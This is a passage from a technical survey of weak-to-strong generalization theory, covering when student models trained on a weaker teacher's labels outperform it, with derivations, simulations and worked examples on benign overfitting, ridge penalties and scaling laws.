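They prove that the student's training loss on the weak labels falls below any chosen positive level. Its test error depends on

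A = m·p_b²·‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d).

- If A is above one constant, overfitting is benign. The error on hard-only inputs is at most exp(−A/C) for another constant C, and the error on the other inputs is also small.
- If A is below a third constant, overfitting is harmful, and the total test error is at least 0.12·p_h.

In the second result, "harmful" means only that a fixed share of the hard-only errors remains. The student could still beat its teacher. The teacher's error is about 0.5·p_h, so a student with an error of 0.12·p_h would have removed about three quarters of it.

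A rough estimate shows where A comes from. Training on the correctly labeled both-pattern inputs makes the hard pattern contribute on the order of m·p_b·‖ν‖² to the score on a new input. The student has also memorized m noise patches, each of which has an inner product of typical size σ²√d with the new noise patch. Because the signs of these inner products are random, they add up to about σ²√(md). Dividing the hard pattern's contribution by this total and squaring gives A. The square root of A corresponds to the ratio of survival to contamination in Wu and Sahai's linear model.

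The simulations by Oh and colleagues use p_b = 0.3, ‖ν‖ = 0.35, σ = 0.1 and d = 2,000, so A is about 13.5 with 2,000 weak labels. If p_b were halved to 0.15, the same value of A would require 8,000 weak labels, because each label would carry half as much signal on average and the ratio of signal to noise grows only as the square root of the number of labels. Halving the length of the hard pattern instead would require 32,000, sixteen times the original number.

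The estimate by Shin and colleagues would only double the number of labels, to keep 600 both-pattern inputs in the training set. The formula for A requires 1,200, because the student also memorizes noise from inputs that do not help it learn the hard pattern. By the same rough calculation, training on just the 600 both-pattern inputs among the original 2,000 would raise A from 13.5 to 45. (The theorem itself does not cover this case, since it assumes that all three types are present.)

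Shin and colleagues propose a way to find such inputs without clean labels. They treat inputs as hard-only if the teacher has low confidence on them. Among the rest, they select those whose features have a large inner product with the features of some hard-only input.

The theorem also requires p_b to be at least a large constant times p_h, which limits how weak the teacher can be. For example, if p_b is at least ten times p_h, hard-only inputs make up at most one eleventh of the data and the teacher's error is below 5%. Wu and Sahai's theorem, by contrast, allows a teacher barely better than chance.

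### Long training on many weak labels

With enough weak labels, the student learns both patterns before it memorizes much noise. This data-abundant regime begins when m·p_b·‖ν‖² is much larger than σ²d. Oh and colleagues prove that in this regime there is a stopping time at which the student predicts the correct label for every training input, including those the teacher labeled wrongly. Its training error on the weak labels therefore equals the teacher's error rate on those inputs, and its error on new inputs is close to zero.

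In their simulations, longer training usually undid this gain, and the student ended up doing about as well as its teacher or worse. Oh and colleagues do not prove that this decline occurs, but they offer an explanation based on the logistic loss. Under this loss, an input has less influence on the filters as the student fits that input's weak label better. If the student's score in favor of the weak label is z, that influence is 1/(1 + e^z).

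Suppose the student gives every training input a score of 2 in favor of the correct label. An input with a correct weak label then has an influence of 0.12, and one with a wrong weak label has an influence of 0.88. In the simulations, p_b and p_h are both 0.3, so 100 inputs contain on average 60 correctly labeled hard patches and 30 wrongly labeled ones. The correctly labeled patches have a total influence of about 7 and the wrongly labeled ones about 26, so further training weakens the hard pattern that the student had learned. The inputs with both patterns do little to prevent this, because the easy pattern alone is enough to fit their labels.

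Stopping early avoids this reversal. In the data-scarce regime, the student can train to completion, because it memorizes noise to fit the labels and so fits wrong ones about as fast as correct ones. All inputs then keep similar influence, and the correctly labeled hard patches remain in the majority.

Too many weak labels can thus be as bad as too few for a student trained to completion. Zeinalpour and Najafi also find this in linear regression.

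### Simulations and modified handwritten digits

Oh and colleagues trained a teacher on 5,000 clean labels from their data model, with p_e = 0.4 and the other values as above. The teacher reached a test accuracy of 85.1%, close to the 85% limit that results from guessing on hard-only inputs. They then trained students with 50 filters per group on weak-label training sets of three different sizes.

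| Weak labels | A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | fits every weak label; test accuracy stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | test accuracy rises above the teacher's by the end of training |
| 20,000 | 135 | test accuracy is nearly perfect early on, then declines |

The results follow the predicted pattern but do not directly test the theorem. Even if every constant and logarithm in the theorem's conditions were 1, the data-scarce regime would end at about 114 weak labels. The theorem also requires d to be much larger than m, but both are 2,000 in the middle run. Benign overfitting therefore seems to extend beyond the proven conditions.

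The second experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Oh and colleagues dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard patterns, and replaced the border of every image with noise. They then joined pairs of images whose digits were both even or both odd, and the task was to classify each pair as even or odd. The teacher was a network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 clean labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, with the student's standard deviation in brackets.

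| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts for students trained for a long time. But the evidence is modest, because only the gain at 1,000 labels exceeds the student's standard deviation.

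### What feature learning adds to the linear theory

As in the linear account, the number of weak labels has to pass a threshold, and the trained network fits individual labels with noise directions that hardly affect new inputs. But Wu and Sahai's student has a high-variance feature for the correct label before training begins, while the student of Oh and colleagues learns its useful feature during training. It starts with random filters that barely detect the hard pattern, and the weak labels on inputs that contain both patterns turn some of these filters into detectors for the hard pattern.

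Oh and colleagues show that feature learning can produce the gain, but not that it is necessary. They do not test a student with fixed features that trains only its output weights. Such a student might also succeed on the same data, because random ReLU filters can also respond to both signs of the hard pattern.

The data are also designed in a way that favors this mechanism. The patterns are exact copies of a few fixed vectors, and the noise is perpendicular to all of them. Even in the MNIST experiment, the researchers chose which digits would be hard. In real data, the two kinds of pattern may be difficult to separate, and a teacher may make systematic mistakes on inputs that contain both. The proof covers only a two-layer network that starts from random weights, whereas a language model has many layers and has been extensively pretrained.

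### Students that start from pretraining

Moniri and Hassani consider a student that has already learned the hard part of a task in pretraining. In their model, the correct output is the sum of two functions, each depending on a different direction in the input space. The direction is easy to find for the function with a linear trend and hard to find for the one without. A teacher that starts from random weights and takes one gradient step learns only the easy direction. One gradient step on the teacher's labels then teaches the student the easy direction without erasing the hard one.

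The paper compares the student's learning from the teacher to holding a conversation in a new language, where the teacher supplies the vocabulary and grammar and the student can already reason. Its theorem concerns the directions in the student's first layer and does not compare test errors. The paper also warns that longer training could make the student forget the hard direction.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, follow a pretrained two-layer student through many gradient steps. Pretraining has narrowed the target direction to an s-dimensional subspace, and the student trains on inputs drawn almost entirely from that subspace. The teacher is a small network specialized in the target task. Up to logarithmic factors, about s^1.5 weak labels are enough for a constant fraction of the student's target-task neurons to align with the target direction,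 regardless of the full input dimension. Neurons for other tasks keep their own directions if those tasks have enough neurons.

In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and s = 128, the target neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for a related second task kept an alignment close to 1.0 with their own correct direction. Standard fine-tuning on labels from the correct function instead pulled the second task's neurons toward the target direction, reaching an alignment of about 0.8 with it.

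Standard fine-tuning also used inputs from the whole space and did not transform the labels in the same way, so the comparison does not show that weak labels preserve knowledge better than correct ones. The student's advantage over its teacher is that it keeps knowledge of other tasks, which the teacher never had. The theorem does not show that the student corrects the teacher on the target task, because the teacher's errors limit the alignment the theorem guarantees. Awano and Suzuki do not analyze the training of the output weights, so the effect on test error remains open.

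Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make the stronger claim that pretraining is essential for weak-to-strong generalization in language models. In their model, the student must find one direction, and the correct output is a function of that direction with no linear or quadratic trend. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the input dimension, a student starting from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from clean labels. They represent pretraining by principal component analysis of unlabeled inputs, which gives the student a starting direction close to the correct one.

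From such a start, they prove an upper bound on the student's squared distance from the correct direction. The bound falls during training toward a floor of at least 2φ²/c², where φ limits the error that weak labels introduce into the gradient and c measures the curvature of the loss. The proof applies within a region around the correct direction. A teacher in this region has a squared distance of at most φ²/c², because the weak-label gradient is zero at the teacher's direction. This is below the floor, so the bound cannot show that the student improves on such a teacher.

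The student has to start inside the region, so a teacher outside it is further from the correct direction than the student is at the start. The student then needs the weak labels mainly to choose between its starting direction and the opposite one, which principal component analysis cannot tell apart. For the three nonlinear functions that Yao and colleagues examine, the proven region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, so pretraining must nearly solve the task. Their simulations suggest that the usable region can extend to about 50 degrees. In those simulations, the error of well-pretrained students quickly fell below the teacher's, then slowly rose back toward it when training continued.

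The failure from a random start is consistent with the results of Oh and colleagues, whose student also begins with random weights. Their hard pattern is the same vector, up to its sign, whenever it appears, so it affects the gradient from the first step. In these models, whether a student needs pretraining therefore depends on how easily gradient descent can detect the feature that the teacher lacks.

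## Whether the student can fit the weak labels completely

The results described so far conflict on whether students should be trained to completion. The infinitely wide students of Medvedev and colleagues and of Oliveira and Paquette must stop training early, or they end up with exactly their teacher's error. Wu and Sahai, and Xue and colleagues, prove that students can improve greatly on their teachers while fitting every weak label. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* that ordinary training on weak labels brings little benefit.

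Much of this conflict comes from different assumptions about whether the student's features can represent the teacher's errors and whether the student has fewer weak labels than features.

### Two assumptions that separate the results

The table sorts the models by these assumptions.

| Can the student represent the teacher's errors? | Number of weak labels | Effect of training to completion | Models |
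|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | more than the student's features | the student copies the teacher, errors included | Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette; Somerstep and colleagues with a biased teacher; Moniri and Hassani when m > d |
| Yes | fewer than the student's features | the student can leave most of the errors behind if the spectrum is suitable | Wu and Sahai; Zeinalpour and Najafi when m < d; Moniri and Hassani when m < d |
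| No | fewer than the student's features | spare low-variance features absorb the errors and barely affect new inputs | Xue and colleagues |
| No | more than the student's features | the errors stay unfitted | Charikar and colleagues; Dong and colleagues |

In the random-feature models, the student trains on the teacher's predictions for the whole population, so it effectively has more labels than features, however many features it has. Similarly, the convolutional student of Oh and colleagues can train to completion when data are scarce but has to stop early when data are abundant.

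A single teacher's errors can belong to more than one row. For example, the students in the papers by Xue and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues copy one part of the teacher's error and lose most of the rest. Xue and colleagues also describe an account by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan in which students correct errors only by not fitting the mislabeled examples, and object that it leaves out benign overfitting.

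Limited data can do part of the work of early stopping. Consider again the ReLU networks with p-dimensional inputs, a quadratic target and a teacher of width p⁵, whose error is of order p⁻³. Suppose an infinitely wide student interpolates m = p⁵ weak labels instead of training on the whole population. In the terms of Bartlett and colleagues, about p⁴ directions count as large, and the remaining ones have an effective rank of about p⁶. If the teacher's errors behave like random noise, the student keeps an error of order

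p⁻³ · (p⁴/p⁵ + p⁵/p⁶) = p⁻⁴ (up to a constant factor).

The student would then outperform its teacher without stopping early, though stopping at the best time on unlimited data gives p⁻⁶. This is a rough estimate, and Oliveira and Paquette do not analyze finite samples, but it suggests that their student has to stop early because its supply of weak labels is unlimited, not simply because it is wide.

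### Matching the teacher on some inputs or on all of them

A student can agree with its teacher on every training input and still disagree with it elsewhere, as a small example shows. Suppose the student has ten independent features, z and u₁ to u₉, each equal to +1 or −1. The correct output is z, but the teacher predicts z + u₁, so its mean squared error is 1. The student can represent the teacher's prediction exactly.

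Suppose the student sees two inputs. On the first, all ten features are +1, so the weak label is 2. On the second, z is +1 and the other features are −1, so the weak label is 0. The minimum-norm interpolator predicts

z + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₉)/9.

This gives 2 on the first input and 0 on the second, exactly as the teacher does. But on new inputs, the nine small terms have independent signs and mostly cancel. The mean square of their sum is 1/9, so the student's error is about 0.11.

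The two training inputs aren't enough to identify which of the nine features the teacher used, because all nine change sign together. The minimum-norm rule divides the weight equally among them. With ten linearly independent inputs, only the teacher's own weights would fit the labels, and the student's error would rise to 1.

This pair of inputs is convenient because it keeps the signal feature separate from the others. With two random inputs, the rule would usually spread part of the signal over the other features. A student needs some protection against that loss, and in Wu and Sahai's model the high variance of the favored features provides it.

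### Interpolation compared with class averaging

Even where interpolation succeeds, another method may work better. In simulations of their model, Wu and Sahai compared interpolation with an averaging classifier, whose weights are the mean of the positively labeled inputs. These weights resemble the result of the first few steps of gradient descent.

Wu and Sahai trained each teacher on 50 clean labels and gave the students between 50 and about 160 weak ones. For each of four feature settings, they trained eight teachers, with 16 students per teacher, and measured accuracy on 100 test inputs. Their theory correctly predicted which two settings would allow weak-to-strong generalization, for both averaging and interpolation. But averaging was significantly more accurate, which they take as support for stopping gradient descent early. As expected, students trained on clean labels did better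 than those trained on the same number of weak ones.

The theory makes the same predictions for averaging and interpolation because the two methods are nearly the same in the limit. When the ridge penalty λ is very large, the ridge regression weights are close to Xᵀy/λ, which is proportional to the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. Averaging is therefore much like ridge regression with a very large penalty, since the small size of the weights does not affect classification. In Wu and Sahai's limit, XXᵀ is close to d times the identity, so the interpolator also points along Xᵀy.

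At realistic sizes, the favored features also contribute noticeably to XXᵀ. Interpolation then divides the weights on these features by roughly 1 + μ_m, where μ_m = am/s as before, while the noise from the unfavored features stays about the same. The theorem requires μ_m to approach zero, but this can be slow. If u is 0.1 below q + r, μ_m is still about 0.68 at n = 50.

In the worked example with 10,000 clean labels, the higher accuracy estimates, 83% with 40,000 weak labels and 91% with 158,000, left out the division by 1 + μ_m, so they describe averaging. For the interpolating student, μ_m is 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the estimates fall to about 80% and 84%, both still well above the teacher's 62%. Overfitting is benign here in the sense that its effect on accuracy disappears in the limit, but at this sample size it lowers accuracy by up to seven percentage points.

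But averaging gives high-variance features too much influence. Suppose two features have variances 100 and 25, and the correct label is the sign of their sum after each is rescaled to variance 1. Even with unlimited labels, the averaging classifier weights the rescaled features 4 to 1 instead of equally. Its weight vector is then 31 degrees away from the correct direction, which limits its accuracy to about 83%. Less regularization would let the student learn the second feature properly.

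Hastie and colleagues found regression cases where interpolation is the best choice because the low-variance features already provide enough regularization.

### A ridge penalty that corrects the teacher

Moniri and Hassani study what a ridge penalty can do when the teacher and student use the same d features, all with variance 1, so that the features give the student no advantage. The correct output is a linear function of the features with mean square 1, and each of the n clean labels is the correct output plus random noise of variance v. The teacher fits the clean labels with penalty λ_T, and the student fits m of the teacher's predictions with penalty λ_S. Each penalty is added to the mean squared training error, not to the sum. The results are for the limit in which n, m and d grow in proportion.

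Two averages over new inputs describe the teacher. Let G be the average of its squared prediction, and H the average product of its prediction and the correct output. Its mean squared error, leaving out the label noise, is

teacher's error = 1 − 2H + G.

The student shrinks the teacher's weights. Along a direction in which its m training inputs have variance s, it keeps a share s/(s + λ_S) of them. If c₁ is the average share over all directions and c₂ the average of the squared shares, then Moniri and Hassani's Theorem 4 is equivalent to

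student's error = 1 − 2c₁H + c₂G.

Both terms shrink, but the student benefits only from the reduction in G. Since every share lies between 0 and 1, 1 − c₂ is at most twice 1 − c₁. The student therefore cannot improve on the teacher unless G is greater than H, which means that the teacher's predictions are too large on average. In this model that happens exactly when

λ_T < v·d/n.

The right-hand side is the best penalty for the teacher. A student can thus correct a teacher with too little regularization, but not one with the right amount or too much.

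For example, take 500 features, 2,000 clean labels, 2,000 weak labels and v = 1. A teacher with no penalty has H = 1 and G = 1.333, so its error is 0.333. A student with no penalty copies the teacher. With λ_S = 0.25, the student has c₁ = 0.764 and c₂ = 0.593, and its error falls to 0.263. A teacher with the best penalty, also 0.25, would have an error of 0.236.

This improvement is limited. Multiplying the original teacher's predictions by 0.75 would reduce its error to 0.25, which is lower than the trained student's error. In this model, c₂ is never less than c₁², so no student does better than a teacher whose predictions have been rescaled by the best constant. For the same reason, a student that uses only the sign of its prediction never becomes more accurate than its teacher. The gains in Wu and Sahai's model differ because the student's score moves closer to the correct direction.

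### Too few labels to interpolate safely

When m is below d, an interpolating student keeps the teacher's weights completely in m directions and loses them in the other d − m. Both c₁ and c₂ are then m/d, so

student's error = (m/d) · teacher's error + (1 − m/d) · 1.

The 1 at the end is the error of always predicting zero, so interpolation helps only if the teacher's error is larger than that. This is also why the noise had to be so large in the equal-variance version of Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression model.

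Moniri and Hassani simulate this regime with 500 features, 2,000 clean labels, 416 weak labels and v = 4. The table applies their formula when the teacher has no penalty.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Teacher without a penalty | 1.33 |
| Student that interpolates | 1.28 |
| Student with λ_S = 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Teacher with the best penalty | 0.53 |

The interpolating student improves slightly on a very poor teacher, and a student with a ridge penalty improves on that teacher much more. In the equal-variance model, a small ridge penalty beats interpolation whenever the student can outperform its teacher. Raising the penalty slightly above zero changes c₂ twice as fast as c₁, which lowers the student's error if G is greater than H. If G is not greater than H, interpolation is the best choice, but the student cannot outperform its teacher.

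With few weak labels, a ridge penalty may not be enough either. Writing g for d/m, which is above 1 here, Theorem 4 implies that some penalty produces a gain only if

G/H > 1 + 1/(4g − 4√(g² − g) − 1).

For 416 labels, the right-hand side is about 1.54. A teacher without a penalty has G/H = 2.33 when v = 4, but only 1.33 when v = 1. In the second case no penalty allows a student with 416 weak labels to outperform the teacher, though a student with 2,000 can. (The corresponding condition printed in the May 2025 version of the paper has different signs and contradicts Theorem 4, so the figures here come from Theorem 4.)

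A penalty can help the student more when its strength differs between directions. In Moniri and Hassani's second model, pretraining gives the student one direction whose correlation with the correct weights is ζ, and the penalty along this direction is very weak. This student can outperform even a teacher with the best ordinary penalty. With 500 features, 2,000 labels of each kind and v = 1, that teacher's error is 0.236. For ζ = 0.98 and λ_S = 1, their formula gives the student an error of 0.113.

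Weakening the penalty along one direction is mathematically the same as increasing the variance of the corresponding feature. The second model therefore connects the ridge results to the spiked spectra under which interpolation succeeds. In both cases, the student gains because its training favors the correct direction over the directions that contain most of the teacher's errors.

### The claim that naive training fails

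Somerstep and colleagues doubt that training on weak labels is a good method. In their model, a pretrained student mixes several concepts, such as different personas, and each concept has its own linear function. The student's task is to adopt one of these concepts. The teacher has the right concept but a worse version of its function.

The teacher can be noisy or biased. A noisy teacher gives the correct output plus independent random errors. A student that fits these labels by least squares is correct on average, but it needs more data than it would with clean labels. A biased teacher uses the wrong weights, so its errors are systematic.

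For the biased teacher they prove a lower bound on the error of naive fine-tuning, which fits the weak labels with a penalty of strength η for moving away from the pretrained model. The student's expected squared error is at least

[B_T + η²B₀ + η(1 − α)(1 − c)] / (1 + η)².

B_T and B₀ are the squared biases of the teacher and the pretrained model. α is the weight of the right concept in the pretrained mixture, and c is the inner product of the teacher's weights and the correct ones. When η = 0, the bound is B_T, so the student does no better than its teacher.

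A positive η can lower the bound. If B_T is 0.4, B₀ is 0.5, α is 0.5 and c is 0.8, setting η = 1 lowers it to 0.25. The proposition then no longer rules out a student error below 0.4, though it doesn't prove that the student achieves one. The limit at η = 0 is firm, but the broader claim that naive training has little benefit depends on how much the two models' biases differ.

Somerstep and colleagues propose changing the labels instead. They put some weakly labeled examples in the pretrained model's prompt and have it produce new labels for the other inputs. The student then trains on these refined labels. The method depends on the correct function already being part of the pretrained mixture, so that the weak examples only have to identify it. In their example, a model learns to talk like a pirate from a weaker model's inaccurate answers. With refinement, it can adopt the style and still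 use its own knowledge of the facts.

Wu and Sahai reply that naive training does succeed under the conditions given in their theorem. Somerstep and colleagues describe their theory as distinct from work of this kind. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. At η = 0, the bound applies to an ordinary least-squares fit, which has a unique solution only when there are at least as many weak labels as features. The student can also represent the teacher's function exactly. These are the conditions for imitation in the first row of the table.

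Having fewer labels than features would not be enough to reverse the conclusion. Somerstep and colleagues' inputs have the same variance in every direction, so nothing favors the correct function. Gradient descent that starts from the pretrained weights would stop at the nearest solution that fits the labels. In high dimensions its error would be roughly

(m/d) · B_T + (1 − m/d) · B₀,

by the same reasoning as for the interpolating ridge student. The student would outperform its teacher only if the pretrained model was already better than the teacher. The substantive disagreement is therefore about whether pretraining gives the correct function a high variance in the student's features, as Wu and Sahai assume, or merely includes it as one possibility among several.

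### Deciding for a particular student

A researcher could first compare the number of weak labels with the effective rank of the student's features, a check that needs no clean labels. If the labels greatly outnumber the feature directions with appreciable variance, a student trained to completion will probably copy every error it can represent. A more direct check is to compare the student's predictions with the teacher's on fresh inputs. If they match on both fresh and training inputs, the student is imitating the teacher and needs a stronger penalty, earlier stopping or fewer labels.

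If the predictions differ, the student may be better or worse than its teacher, and Li and Cai's examples show that unlabeled data may not be enough to tell which. A researcher can find out with a small set of clean labels. In regression, the researcher can use them to estimate H and compare it with G. If G is larger, the teacher's predictions are too large, and shrinking them somewhat would help even before any student is trained.

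Clean labels also allow a direct comparison of an interpolating student with students that use a penalty or stop early. The precision depends on how often two students disagree, because inputs on which they agree do not affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 15% of inputs, 500 clean labels give a standard error of at most about 1.7 percentage points for that difference. This would be enough to detect the seven-point gap between averaging and interpolation in the worked example, but not the three-point gap with 40,000 weak labels.

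## How the number of student features changes the result

Whether more features help a student learn from the same weak labels depends on what the features are and what stays fixed as their number grows. In a linear model, the extra features may be low-variance directions that only absorb errors, or they may carry part of the correct function. In a random-feature model, they are additional random mixtures of the same underlying functions.

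### More low-variance directions

In Wu and Sahai's spiked model, the exponent p sets the number of student features, d = n^p. Take the student of the earlier worked example, with q = 0.9 and r = 0.4, keep its teacher, with q_weak + r_weak = 1.35, and vary only p. The printed condition for success with m = n^u weak labels is then

u > 1.35 − min(0.6, p − 1.6),

while the theorem's other conditions keep u below both 1.3 and (p + 0.95)/2.

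| p | Student features at n = 10,000 | Variance of a favored feature | Values of u that allow success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.5 million | about 16 | none |
| 1.8 | 16 million | 100 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 100 million | about 630 | 1 to 1.3 |

At p = 1.6 the threshold is 1.35, which is out of reach because u has to stay below 1.275. At p = 2.0 the threshold is 0.95, so every admissible u above 1 is enough. (With the lower, unproved threshold, a student with p = 1.6 would succeed for u between 1.2 and 1.275. A larger p would still reduce the number of labels needed.)

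The favored features hold a fixed share of the total variance d, so raising d also raises the variance of each favored feature (third column). Because the larger student has a stronger signal direction as well as more features, these figures do not show that adding useless features helps.

We can also see this by dividing every feature by √d, which leaves the interpolator's predictions unchanged. The favored variance then no longer depends on d, and the unfavored features split a fixed total variance among more directions as d grows. This helps the student because a new input overlaps less with the noise the student memorized.

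If the student instead receives more features of variance 1 and the favored variance λ_F stays the same, it does worse. As long as noise from the unfavored features dominates, the earlier estimate of the student's ratio of survival to contamination reduces to

SU/CN ≈ ρλ_F · √(m/d),

where ρ is the correlation between the teacher's score and the true signal. If λ_F grows in proportion to d, the ratio grows like √d. If λ_F is fixed, the ratio falls like 1/√d, because each added feature increases the implicit penalty on the signal.

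For the interpolating student with 16 million features and 40,000 weak labels, the estimated accuracy was about 80%. With ten times as many features, the estimate rises to 91% if the favored variance increases from 100 to 1,000, but falls to 67% if it stays at 100. The printed threshold for weak labels also rises with the number of features when the favored variance is fixed at n^0.5. Increasing p from 1.8 to 2.0 raises the threshold's exponent from 1.15 to 1.35, which at n = 10,000 is an increase from 40,000 to about 250,000 weak labels.

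### Directions that carry part of the correct function

A student with few labels may be unable to learn a direction that carries part of the correct function. Including that direction in the labels then does harm, even though the student needs it to represent the function. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) worked out which directions are worth including. Their student is the minimum-norm interpolator of m labels from another linear model, the surrogate. Both models use the same features, which outnumber the labels. They ask which surrogate weights would give the student the lowest error.

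Let ψᵢ be the variance along the ith direction and βᵢ the correct weight on it. The student's implicit penalty ν solves

ψ₁/(ψ₁ + ν) + ψ₂/(ψ₂ + ν) + … = m,

which is the equation for the capacity edge of a random-feature teacher with m in place of M_T. The student retains a share sᵢ = ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + ν) of whatever its labels contain along direction i. If the surrogate's weight is gᵢβᵢ and the labels also contain random noise of variance v, the student's error is approximately

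Σ ψᵢβᵢ²(1 − gᵢsᵢ)² + h · [v + Σ ψᵢβᵢ²gᵢ²(1 − sᵢ)²],

with H = Σ sᵢ²/m and h = H/(1 − H). The first sum is the signal lost to shrinkage, which a surrogate could offset by exaggerating its weights. The second sum comes from the part of the labels that the student fits but does not learn. This part has the same effect as random noise, so exaggerating a low-variance direction makes matters worse.

Minimizing the error for each direction separately gives

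gᵢ = sᵢ / (sᵢ² + h(1 − sᵢ)²).

This factor is above 1 when sᵢ exceeds H and below 1 when sᵢ is smaller than H, so the best surrogate overweights the strong features and underweights the weak ones. Ildiz and colleagues also consider a surrogate that must either keep each correct weight unchanged or drop it. Direction i contributes ψᵢβᵢ² to the error if dropped and ψᵢβᵢ²(1 − sᵢ)²/(1 − H) if kept, so the best surrogate of this kind keeps only directions with (1 − sᵢ)² below 1 − H. Dropping a direction removes it from the labels but leaves the student's features unchanged.

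Suppose that ψᵢ = i⁻² and ψᵢβᵢ² = i^(−1.5), that the student has 200 labels and that the number of features is very large. H is then about 1/2. The best surrogate exaggerates roughly the first 127 directions, while the surrogate that can only keep or drop directions keeps about the first 198. According to the formula, without label noise, the student's error with the best surrogate is 62% of its error with true labels. With the keep-or-drop surrogate it is 64%, so nearly all the benefit comes from leaving out the weak directions.

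This result compares the student with a student trained on true labels, not with the surrogate. In the same example, the keep-or-drop surrogate's error is 48% of the error of a student trained on true labels, so the student trained on the surrogate's labels is worse than the surrogate. Every surrogate that only drops features outperforms its student, because the student misses everything the surrogate dropped and adds its own errors. Ildiz and colleagues describe their result as weak-to-strong training that outperforms strong labels, but it is not weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense.

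The gain is also limited to a constant factor. If ψᵢ = i^(−α) and ψᵢβᵢ² = i^(−b), and the noise is small enough, the student's error falls as m^(−(b−1)) when b < 2α + 1 and as m^(−2α) when b > 2α + 1. Ildiz and colleagues prove that the exponent is the same for true labels and the best surrogate. The best cutoffs grow in proportion to m, so the surrogate alters the same relative part of the spectrum at every sample size. In the example, both errors fall as m^(−1/2), and m labels from the best surrogate give the same error as about 2.6m true labels, however large m is.

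Surrogate labels also give no gain if all directions have equal variance or if the student has more labels than features, because in both cases the best surrogate is the correct function itself.

Ildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier, ResNet-50, on labels from three small convolutional networks. The students outperformed the networks that labeled their data but did worse than students trained on true labels. The researchers think this gap arose because the small networks did not select features as the theory prescribes, but they did not test that explanation.

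### Random-feature models of finite width

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find that the student's scaling exponent can be better than its teacher's. (This is a different Wu from the one in Wu and Sahai.) The teacher has M_T random features and fits n clean labels, with noise variance v, using penalty λ_T. The student has M_S random features of its own and fits the teacher's predictions on m fresh inputs using penalty λ_S. Both penalties are added to the sum of squared errors. This student has finite width and finite data, unlike the infinitely wide students that stop training early.

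Let ψᵢ now be the kernel's eigenvalues and bᵢ the coefficients of the correct function. Each model has an effective penalty that combines the effects of its explicit penalty, sample size and width. After some rearrangement, the equation for the teacher's effective penalty ν_T is

ν_T · (n − D)(1 − D/M_T) = λ_T, with D = Σ ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + ν_T).

D is roughly the number of directions that the teacher learns, and it cannot exceed n or M_T. With unlimited clean data, D equals M_T, as for the teacher models that Oliveira and Paquette study. With unlimited width and no penalty, D equals n, as in interpolation. The student's ν_S solves the same equation with m, M_S and λ_S.

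Write tᵢ = ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + ν_T) and sᵢ = ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + ν_S) for the shares of direction i that the two models retain. When both are very wide, the deterministic equivalent of the student's error is

Σ bᵢ²[1 − 2sᵢtᵢ + Aᵢtᵢ² + G(1 − tᵢ)²] + vG,

where

Aᵢ = sᵢ² + h(1 − sᵢ)²

G = (Σ Aᵢtᵢ²/n) / (1 − Σ tᵢ²/n).

As before, h is H/(1 − H) with H = Σ sᵢ²/m. Aᵢ is the mean squared size of the student's response when its labels contain a component of size 1 along direction i. Aᵢ has one part that the student learns and one that it turns into noise. G is the share of the clean-label noise that reaches the student's predictions through the teacher. If every Aᵢ were 1, the student would inherit all the noise in the teacher's predictions. Finite widths add more terms, which shrink as M_T and M_S grow.

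Wu and colleagues' guarantee for the deterministic equivalent has an additive error term of about 1/√min(n, m, M_T, M_S) under favorable conditions. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the student's error falls more slowly than this term. They conjecture that the deterministic equivalent also has small relative error for many kinds of features.

### Scaling laws for teacher and student

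To find how fast the errors fall, Wu and colleagues assume power laws:

ψᵢ = i^(−α) and bᵢ² = i^(−(1+2αθ)),

with α > 1 and θ > 0. A larger θ means that the correct function depends less on low-variance directions. Every size is a power of n: m = n^u, M_T = n^(w_T), M_S = n^(w_S), λ_T = n^(−ℓ_T) and λ_S = n^(−ℓ_S). The teacher then learns about n^(z_T) directions and the student about n^(z_S), where

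z_T = min((1 + ℓ_T)/α, 1, w_T)

z_S = min((u + ℓ_S)/α, u, w_S).

The three terms are the limits set by the penalty, the number of labels and the width. The table gives the exponent of each part of the error when θ is between 1/2 and 1 and z_S is below z_T. An exponent of 0.8 means that the part falls like n^(−0.8), and the smallest exponent determines how fast the total error falls.

| Source of error | Exponent for the teacher | Exponent for the student |
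|---|---|---|
| Noise in the clean labels | 1 − z_T | 1 − z_T plus the smaller of z_T − z_S and u − z_S |
| Directions not learned | 2αθz_T | 2αθz_S |
| The model's own random features | w_T + (α − 1)z_T | w_S + (α − 1)z_S |
| The teacher's random features | as above | w_T + (α − 1)z_T plus the smallest of (α + 1)(z_T − z_S), u − z_S and 1 − z_S |

A student can reduce the errors it inherits only if z_S is below both z_T and u, so it must learn fewer directions than its teacher, even if it has more features. If z_S is at least z_T, every part of the teacher's error reaches the student at its original order or higher. But a student with a small z_S also learns less of the correct function, which limits this filtering.

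### One student with three teachers

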